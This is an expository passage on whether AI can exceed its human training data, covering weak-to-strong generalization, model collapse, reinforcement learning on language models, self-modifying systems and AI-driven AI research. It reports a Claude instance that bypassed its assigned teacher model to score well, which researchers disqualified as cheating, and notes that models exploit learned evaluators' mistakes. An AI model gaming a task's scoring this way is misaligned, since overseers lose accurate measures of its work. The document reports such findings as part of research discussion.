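Most people have seen this form of transcendence in chatbots, which can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky in one conversation. But a chatbot also picks up the faults of whoever writes most about a subject. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, expects a model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer.

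### Combining what no single expert knew

Cunningham distinguishes four standards for calling an imitator superhuman. The first is a smaller error than the average person's, the second a smaller error than that of everyone's averaged answer, and the third a smaller error than the best single person's. The fourth and hardest is to beat, on each question, the person who is best at that question. Averaging and selection can meet the first three standards, but selection cannot meet the fourth because it only finds an answer that somebody already had.

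To go further, a model has to combine what different people knew. One expert may know who composed a song and another may know where that composer was born, but neither alone can say where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues tested a somewhat larger model on invented facts of this kind. They trained it on paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 examples that each combined facts from one expert's speciality. The test questions needed facts from two specialities, so no single expert could have answered them.

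The model answered 34% of these questions correctly. Always naming the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20%. The model could recall nearly all the single facts but usually failed to combine them. Rephrasing the single facts in the training text raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the composer's name, raised it to more than 60%.

Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knew each part. That is a reasonable way to classify the mechanism, but none of the model's sources could have given the final answer. Much of human research also consists of connecting facts that different people discovered.

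A text may also record more about the world than its author understood. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on AI risk) gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler used his records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never worked out. A model that learned to predict Brahe's next entry accurately would need something equivalent to Kepler's discovery. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it, as with the murder mystery whose author chose the culprit first.

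Cunningham suggests that whether such knowledge shows up might depend on the prompt. If a model is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it may answer as the people in its training data would. If it is asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may use a pattern that none of them had noticed. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham did not know of a clear real case. Abreu and colleagues say that their taxonomy does not capture such "skill discovery".

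### Students of weaker teachers

An imitator may also do better than its teacher because it cannot copy all of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the true line in the line-fitting program is *y* = 2*x* + 1, and a careless teacher labels the points *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 with the values 4, 4, 6, 10. The correct values are 3, 5, 7 and 9, so every label is off by 1. Least squares still gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1, which is the true line.

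The student program can only draw straight lines, so it could not follow the teacher's zigzag errors. The teacher's squared errors add up to 4 and the student's to 0. The squared gaps between the student's line and the teacher's labels also add up to 4, so the student's improvement over the teacher equals its disagreement with the teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives approximately the same relation in a more general setting. If the teacher had instead set every label 1 too high, the student would have copied the error exactly and gained nothing.

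The term weak-to-strong generalization comes from experiments at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers, let it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success as

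$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of questions about language, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. Burns and colleagues then changed the objective to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost no recovery when the teacher was very weak. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

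Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited labels, the student would learn to imitate the teacher perfectly and the gain would disappear. Some students did get worse as training went on, because they began to copy the teacher's errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of those errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so.

These results are weaker evidence against the origin argument than they seem. The large model outperformed its last teacher, but not the people who wrote its training text. It had been trained on a vast amount of human text, including good answers to questions like those in the test, so the teacher mostly needed to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this "pretraining leakage".

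Later work confirms that the effect is real but uneven. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, found it on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. None of the group's attempts to strengthen the effect worked consistently. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the objective that rewards confidence recovered 61% of the gap on one dataset and −11% on another, where the student did worse than its teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network to predict which of the teacher's answers are correct and gives the student only those, but this requires some correct answers to start with.

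Theorists have also asked how much the student depends on being larger than its teacher. Most explanations rely on some advantage for the student, such as more capacity or an early end to training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and learning rule as its teacher. This student still cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, because it sees only a limited number of labelled examples. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that, for one simple type of model, a student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data increase, even if its teacher's error does not shrink at all.

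Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using AI to search for better training methods. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming, but it did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, in the statistical sense. One copy found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher model and had the student model choose that answer. The researchers disqualified this as cheating, although the same kind of majority vote helped the chess models.

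### When models learn from their own output

Even if a student model can outdo its teacher, repeating the step, with each model writing the training data for the next, tends to make the models worse unless there is a source of correction. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of this problem, which researchers call model collapse. The models lose the rare cases first, and their output becomes less and less varied.

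Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 words for its successor. The probability that the word never appears is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a word is missing from the text one model generates, a successor trained only on that text gives it a probability of zero. The word cannot return in later generations, because it never appears in their training data. A word that survives one round may drop out in the next. Larger samples slow this loss but do not stop it.

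*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and its training may not find the best version it could represent. Each generation of models inherits these errors and adds its own. By the data processing inequality, no generation can recover the lost information from the generated text alone.

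Training only on generated data may not always make models collapse, although the review calls collapse inevitable. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of degrading. However, deep linear networks are much simpler than language models, and a stable dataset isn't necessarily accurate.

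A better-established remedy is to keep the human data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), each generation trained on the original data plus the output of every model since, and the models no longer collapsed. In the example, the rare word would remain in the original text, so every new model would still train on it.

Researchers disagree about how much human data is enough. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites work in which even a small reserve of real data stabilised learning. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions are not enough and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies use different models and mix data in different ways. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) collects results in which a small share of generated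 data sometimes does serious harm and sometimes helps. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists two further conditions from earlier theory: how good the first model is, and how the amount of training data changes from one generation to the next.

Another remedy is to filter what the models produce. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that training on generated data could remain stable with a perfect filter, but finds that a poor filter can make things worse. If an organisation selects generated examples by comparing them with its own small and unrepresentative collection, it throws out good examples that look unfamiliar, and diversity falls faster. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies all assume that the people training the model control the whole process, know which model generated the data, or have correct labels.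 Someone who collects text from the internet may have none of these advantages.

Model collapse therefore supports a narrow version of step 3. If a model learns only from its own text and has nothing to check that text against, there is no reason to expect it to improve, and it is likely to get worse. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output, over millions of games, but it could use the rules of Go to determine which side had won each one.

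## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models past their human data

Reinforcement learning can check a language model's output against something outside the model, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. People who make the modern form of the origin argument accept this, but say the training only brings out what the base model had already absorbed from human text. They think it makes the model more reliable without letting it solve any problem the base model couldn't.

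The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides evaluators into symbolic ones (such as proof checkers), learned ones (trained models), and hybrids of the two. Most of the dispute concerns symbolic evaluators because their scores are the hardest to contest.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way, and described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training began with a base model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without a stage of imitating worked solutions. Each step went as follows:

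1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 attempts at each, with the reasoning first and the answer after it.
2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against prepared test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for following the required format.
3. The training code compared each attempt's reward *rᵢ* with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

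$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. The learning rule changed the parameters to make attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely, with limits on how far one step could move the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and we ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes every step in a correct attempt slightly more likely, including unnecessary ones, because the evaluator checks only the answer. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every *A* is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from the question.

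DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. The model's reasoning grew much longer, and the model increasingly stopped to re-examine a step or try another approach. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

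People supplied the base model's training text, the questions, the correct answers, the test cases and the instruction to reason before answering. They left out worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. They also avoided learned evaluators for these subjects because they had found that a model in large-scale training tends to exploit the evaluators' mistakes.

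### Reliability and reach

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% looks like a new ability, but it need not be one. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds follows the same formula as the search through Ashby's random rules:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it will solve it at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time. If training raises that chance to 40%, the model becomes more reliable on a problem it could already solve. Its single-try score is eight times as high, but its 64-try score gains only four points.

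Training can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve while improving the usual score, pass@1, which is the success rate on a single attempt. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and the trained model solves one on 80% of attempts and the other never. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but average pass@64, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, falls from 96% to 50%.

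At large values of *k*, a model can get correct answers by luck. The answer to every AIME question is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A high score after a thousand tries is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone has read the reasoning. Guessing is much less likely to produce code that passes a whole set of tests.

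### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion, each before and after reinforcement learning. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that had already learned to follow instructions. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts.

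The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed its scores on the 2,000 competition problems it was training on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On 821 problems that the model had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

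In a separate comparison on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To check whether the base model was only guessing, the researchers removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. One case was unclear, but the model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of the other six. In one solution, it calculates that a negative number of townspeople own four items, rejects this as impossible, makes another mistake and then reaches the right answer, 73. So a model can correct itself before any reinforcement learning, although this example was hand-picked from 2,048 samples.

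Yue and colleagues think language models differ from Go programs because they have many more possible moves to choose from. A Go program can start with random play and still finish games, but random words almost never form a correct proof. A language model needs training on human text to produce anything worth rewarding, and that training also keeps it close to what it already tends to write. They found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

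This is good evidence that common training methods in 2025 mostly improved reliability. But it compares a trained model with its own base model, and the problems a base model can solve are not the same as those a person can solve. If a base model produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, that proof may be one no person has written. Someone still has to find it among the 999 failures, and reinforcement learning makes that search unnecessary.

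### Longer training and wider sampling

Researchers at NVIDIA had a different explanation: most training runs stop too early. In their 2025 project ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and following instructions. They concluded that it had learned to solve problems the starting model could not, especially in areas where the starting model was weak.

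Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) checked that claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Several of these researchers also work on NVIDIA's training methods. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Luck in sampling would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so most of this imbalance is probably real.

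The results vary widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model scored 96% with one try, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 tries. In counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On a few other puzzles, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead at every number of tries tested.

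The starting model in these experiments had learned from human text and from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Some of the abilities counted as "already there" may therefore have come from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning.

ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted its progress by raising the number of attempts per question from 16 to 512. This might help because larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success about 3% of the time, and a group of 512 about 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that when training raises the probability of the correct answers that were sampled, it can lower the probability of correct answers that were not.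 In their simulations, this loss disappeared once the groups were large enough. They conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning are "artifacts of algorithmic design". The plateau was clearly not a fixed limit, although higher benchmark scores do not prove that the model can solve a wider range of problems.

Studies from 2026 support parts of both positions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the questions on which every attempt fails, which are the ones the model most needs to learn from. To address this, they found problems near the limit of what the model could solve and trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20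 of them before the next round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models.

A defender of the origin argument can fairly say that the new ideas came from the teacher. But a few dozen worked examples seem a small contribution compared with the gain, and the rest of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studies models that use tools over several rounds, for example by looking something up, reading the result and continuing from there. The trained model's lead over the base model grew as *k* increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. Yet the training worked by reweighting strategies the base model already had, and it mostly improved how the model used the information it found.

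These two findings are compatible, because a model that becomes more reliable at small steps can complete longer tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in five billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 37% of attempts. Yet given ten tries at any single step, both models would almost always succeed at least once. The distinction between bringing out an old ability and creating a new one therefore depends partly on how long the test problems are.

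### Problems the starting model never solves

Strictly speaking, there are no problems that a base model cannot solve. A language model gives every possible next word some probability above zero, so it could in principle write any finite proof. This rules out the obvious test, which is to see whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that the base model cannot. In that sense the solution is always "in" the base model, just as Ashby's equation is in the random collisions of air molecules. The claim is interesting only if it means that the model would succeed within a practical number of attempts.

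Failures alone cannot show that *p* is zero, but they limit how large it can be. After *n* failures and no successes, *p* is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 128 failures on one problem, the success rate could still be about 2%, which is high enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to produce some successes to reward.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based it on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the game and generated their own puzzles, so that no model could have read the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given colour pattern and reject all others. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800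 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Scores rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every test. When the researchers returned to all-or-nothing scoring, the model had just enough successes to learn from. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs worked. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the finished model solved the whole family of problems.

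This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a model could already do. People designed the puzzles, the tests and the two-stage scoring, and without partial credit the model would have stayed at zero. But the model found the method for passing all ten tests itself, since a score for passing six doesn't contain that method and the training text had no examples in the new language.

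The success was narrow, though. Sun and colleagues used a different family of tasks, simulations of bouncing balls, to test how far such learning carries over. The trained models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but they remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.

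On current evidence, Yue and colleagues seem right about what standard training usually does, but their finding does not seem to hold in every case. Most of the comparisons involve small models, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest systems. Even a complete answer about base models would not settle the origin argument. Settling it requires problems that no person had solved, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence than any puzzle with a known answer.

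### When people stop supplying the answers

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero required questions with known answers. Training AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, requires only statements to prove, because it works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because every step is checked, AlphaProof gets no reward for guessing a correct final answer.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof's method. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, a translation system based on Google's Gemini models turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. One problem can yield many statements because translations may vary or even change the original. AlphaProof then learned through reinforcement learning to find proofs (Nature Asia, 2025).

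At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) called this the first AI result at the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the competition. People supplied the original problems, Lean and the design of the system, but AlphaProof did not need a human proof of each statement it practised on. According to Nature Asia, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

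Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human questions as well. Several of them also worked on the sceptical study by Yue and colleagues. Their system uses one language model both to set tasks and to solve them. Every task involves a short program in the language Python, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing:

| Type of task | The model is given | It has to find |
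|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and an input | the output |
| Abduction | the program and an output | an input that produces it |
| Induction | inputs and outputs | a program that connects them |

Python runs the programs, rejects invalid tasks and checks the answers. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The reward for setting a task is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, except that a task the solver never solves gets 0. A task solved on two of eight attempts therefore gets 0.75, and one solved on all eight gets 0. The model gets the most reward for setting tasks that it can only just solve.

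This training raised the average mathematics benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by 15.2 points, although all the practice tasks were about programs. Across mathematics and programming, the system scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Larger starting models gained more.

The "zero data" claim is accurate only for the reinforcement-learning stage, in which nobody wrote a question or an answer. The starting model had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, much of it written by people. People also supplied Python, the three types of task, the reward rules and the instruction to make new tasks differ from old ones. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning about space in images, and it also relies on a checker built for the purpose, called a "Geometric Oracle".

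A Python interpreter can compute the correct output of a program that nobody has run before, so the people who supplied the interpreter did not have to know the answers. But it can only check answers to tasks that have a program to run, so any improvement in the model on other tasks has to carry over from code.

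## Systems that change their own learning rules

From Samuel's checkers program to Absolute Zero, people wrote the learning rule and training changed the parameters. But a learning rule is software, and some AI systems now write and improve software. This matters to the origin argument because its defenders can treat the learning rule as the one thing a machine never gets beyond. If a machine can improve the rule it learns by, people supply one fewer item in step 1 of that argument.

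### Whether a designer can build something abler than itself

An old reason to doubt that this could lead very far is that no designer seems able to make anything more intelligent than itself. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quotes François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for training neural networks, as saying that a single human brain "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself", since none of the billions that have lived has done so. The blog post *Morning Coffee* quotes a broader version, in which he says the same of every intelligent entity we know of and concludes that future AI systems will not design anything more intelligent than themselves either.

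A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, objects that this reasoning counts against solving any unsolved problem. For example, billions of people had lived and died by 1900 without building an aeroplane.

Chollet's view also gives little support to the origin argument. He thinks civilization as a whole may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person. But he denies that such a brain could then design a better one by itself, because intelligence depends on tools, books and institutions that no individual creates.

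In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that this denial would have to assume that, in general, once civilization has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had already refuted that premise for chess, and AlphaGo Zero refuted it for Go in three days. MIRI also cites Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, guided by four chess masters. The range of human ability doesn't set a ceiling either, since we can't tell from the cleverest chimpanzee whether humans can reach the Moon.

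These replies refute the general premise, but a game of Go takes very little time or computing power to play and score, whereas an experiment in AI design may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Chollet's better argument is that improving one part of a system turns the other parts into bottlenecks. MIRI answers that the world economy has kept growing because people find ways around bottlenecks. Economists have recently tried to measure how well people can do this in AI research.

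Ewert argues in *Programmer* that generating cognitive ability in principle requires greater cognitive ability, based on his halting-problem argument described earlier. He concludes that an AI system could not build a better one either, so a chain of ever better systems could not start.

However, designers do not have to predict what a system will do. They can run it for a limited time and keep it if it scores well.

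The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar intuition in the late 1940s and thought it was true only below a certain threshold of complexity. The intuition is that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, because a machine that makes other machines seems to need everything its products contain plus the equipment for making them. He thought a machine above the threshold could build others more complicated than itself.

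His design has three parts and a description written on a tape. Part A builds whatever the tape describes, part B copies the tape, and part C operates the other two and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes A, B and C, the machine reproduces itself. If the tape also describes a device D, the machine builds a new machine with A, B, C and D, even though the original has no D.

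Someone had to write the description of D, and by Kolmogorov's measure the offspring contains hardly anything that was not already in the parent and its tape. But von Neumann noticed that a random change to that description would pass to all later generations, as a mutation does. Most such changes would be useless or harmful, so the machines would need some form of selection, as in Ashby's chess player. Von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity and could not say where the threshold lay. His construction concerns complexity rather than intelligence, and although it removes the supposed logical obstacle, it does not show how to get a useful D.

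### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) later used a much larger search to produce DiscoRL, a learning rule in the form of a neural network.

In the notation used for Turing's child machine, a program's parameters θ change according to a fixed rule *U*. DiscoRL gives the rule parameters of its own, η, and changes those too:

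$$\theta_{t+1} = U_\eta(\theta_t, x_t, y_t, r_t), \qquad \eta_{k+1} = \eta_k + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J$$

*J* measures how well agents (here, programs that act in a game and receive rewards) perform after learning by the rule *U*, and β sets the size of each change to η. ∇*J*, called the meta-gradient, shows how to change the rule so that agents would have learned better.

As a simple example, suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, that starts at 0, and its score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. The learning rule moves θ by η times the slope of the score, which is 6 at the start. If η is 0.1, one step takes θ to 0.6 and the score to −5.76. If η is 0.11, one step takes θ to 0.66 and the score to about −5.48. The larger η gives a higher score, so the outer procedure keeps raising η, without being told the best value, until it approaches 0.5. At 0.5, one step takes θ to 3, where the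 score is highest.

DiscoRL has a whole network in place of that one number. The search went through a repeated loop:

1. The network started with random parameters, so at first it was a random and useless learning rule.
2. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, used this shared rule to update what they did and what they predicted.
3. The outer procedure estimated how well the agents were doing and calculated the meta-gradient.
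4. It adjusted the network slightly, and the agents continued under the new rule.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify what an agent should predict, such as the total reward it can expect after a certain action. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues instead gave their agents extra outputs without specifying what these should mean. The learning rule came to use them to predict events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and how undecided the agent would later be between its options.

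The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari video games. It scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to davidlxu's *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester's play is 1.

The search had used the same games, so the tests on unfamiliar ones are better evidence. Without further changes, Disco57 also trained agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in the search. The researchers then added both collections to the search and obtained a stronger rule, Disco103. They tested the two rules on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack, and found that the rules still worked although the agents received quite different information and had different actions to choose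 from. The results were better than the best existing methods on some of these benchmarks and only competitive with them on others.

Samuel wrote the procedure that adjusted his program's weights. For DiscoRL, people wrote an outer procedure, which found the procedure that Disco57 uses. A machine could learn the outer procedure too, but learning it would require another procedure, so some fixed starting point always remains. Legg's theorem still applies to that starting point, but a short program can take in complexity from experience, whether people wrote its learning rule or only the procedure that found the rule.

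### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

DiscoRL discovers a rule for other agents but does not use it to improve its own search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, came closer to improving itself. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies code that scores the result. Language models from Google's Gemini family then propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, stores the promising ones with their scores, and shows some of them to the models as a basis for the next proposals. This is Ashby's method, except that the models make informed guesses instead of random ones.

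AlphaEvolve made a calculation used to train Gemini itself 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%, according to Google DeepMind. It also found a way of assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

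Gemini had therefore helped to train its successors, but only slightly. If every generation cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. The change shortened training without making the resulting model more intelligent, although a company can use the saved time for further training.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, rewrites its own code. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for most real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

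The system begins with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that lets it read and edit files and run commands. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies a record of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the altered agent can still edit programs, it joins the archive with its test score. The system keeps weaker agents too, because a poor one may have a good descendant.

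After 80 steps, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had added better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes without using its descendants' improvements. That run did less well, so some of the gain came from agents getting better at improving agents.

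The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the code that controls how its agents use a language model, but the model itself stayed the same. Calling the whole system "self-improving" is therefore misleading, because the term is accurate only for that code.

| | What the machine changes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | the learning rule for game-playing agents | the games and rewards, the form of the network, the outer procedure |
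| AlphaEvolve | parts of a program, including software for training Gemini | the first program, the scoring code, the search method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the code around a language model | the first agent, the language model, the tests, the method of choosing parents |

### How much AI research AI does

None of the three systems carries out a whole research programme. Companies that build AI now use it for many of the steps, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of this use. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

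Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. These figures come from Anthropic, which based them on its internal messages and documents and acknowledges that its own models did the rating. The rise is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

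The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, for the release of Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

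METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, followed with a partly independent estimate on 5 November. It spent about eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani quote its finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025 (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change.

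METR estimated the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own benchmark index. Its overall range was 1.3 to 3, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that share highly uncertain.

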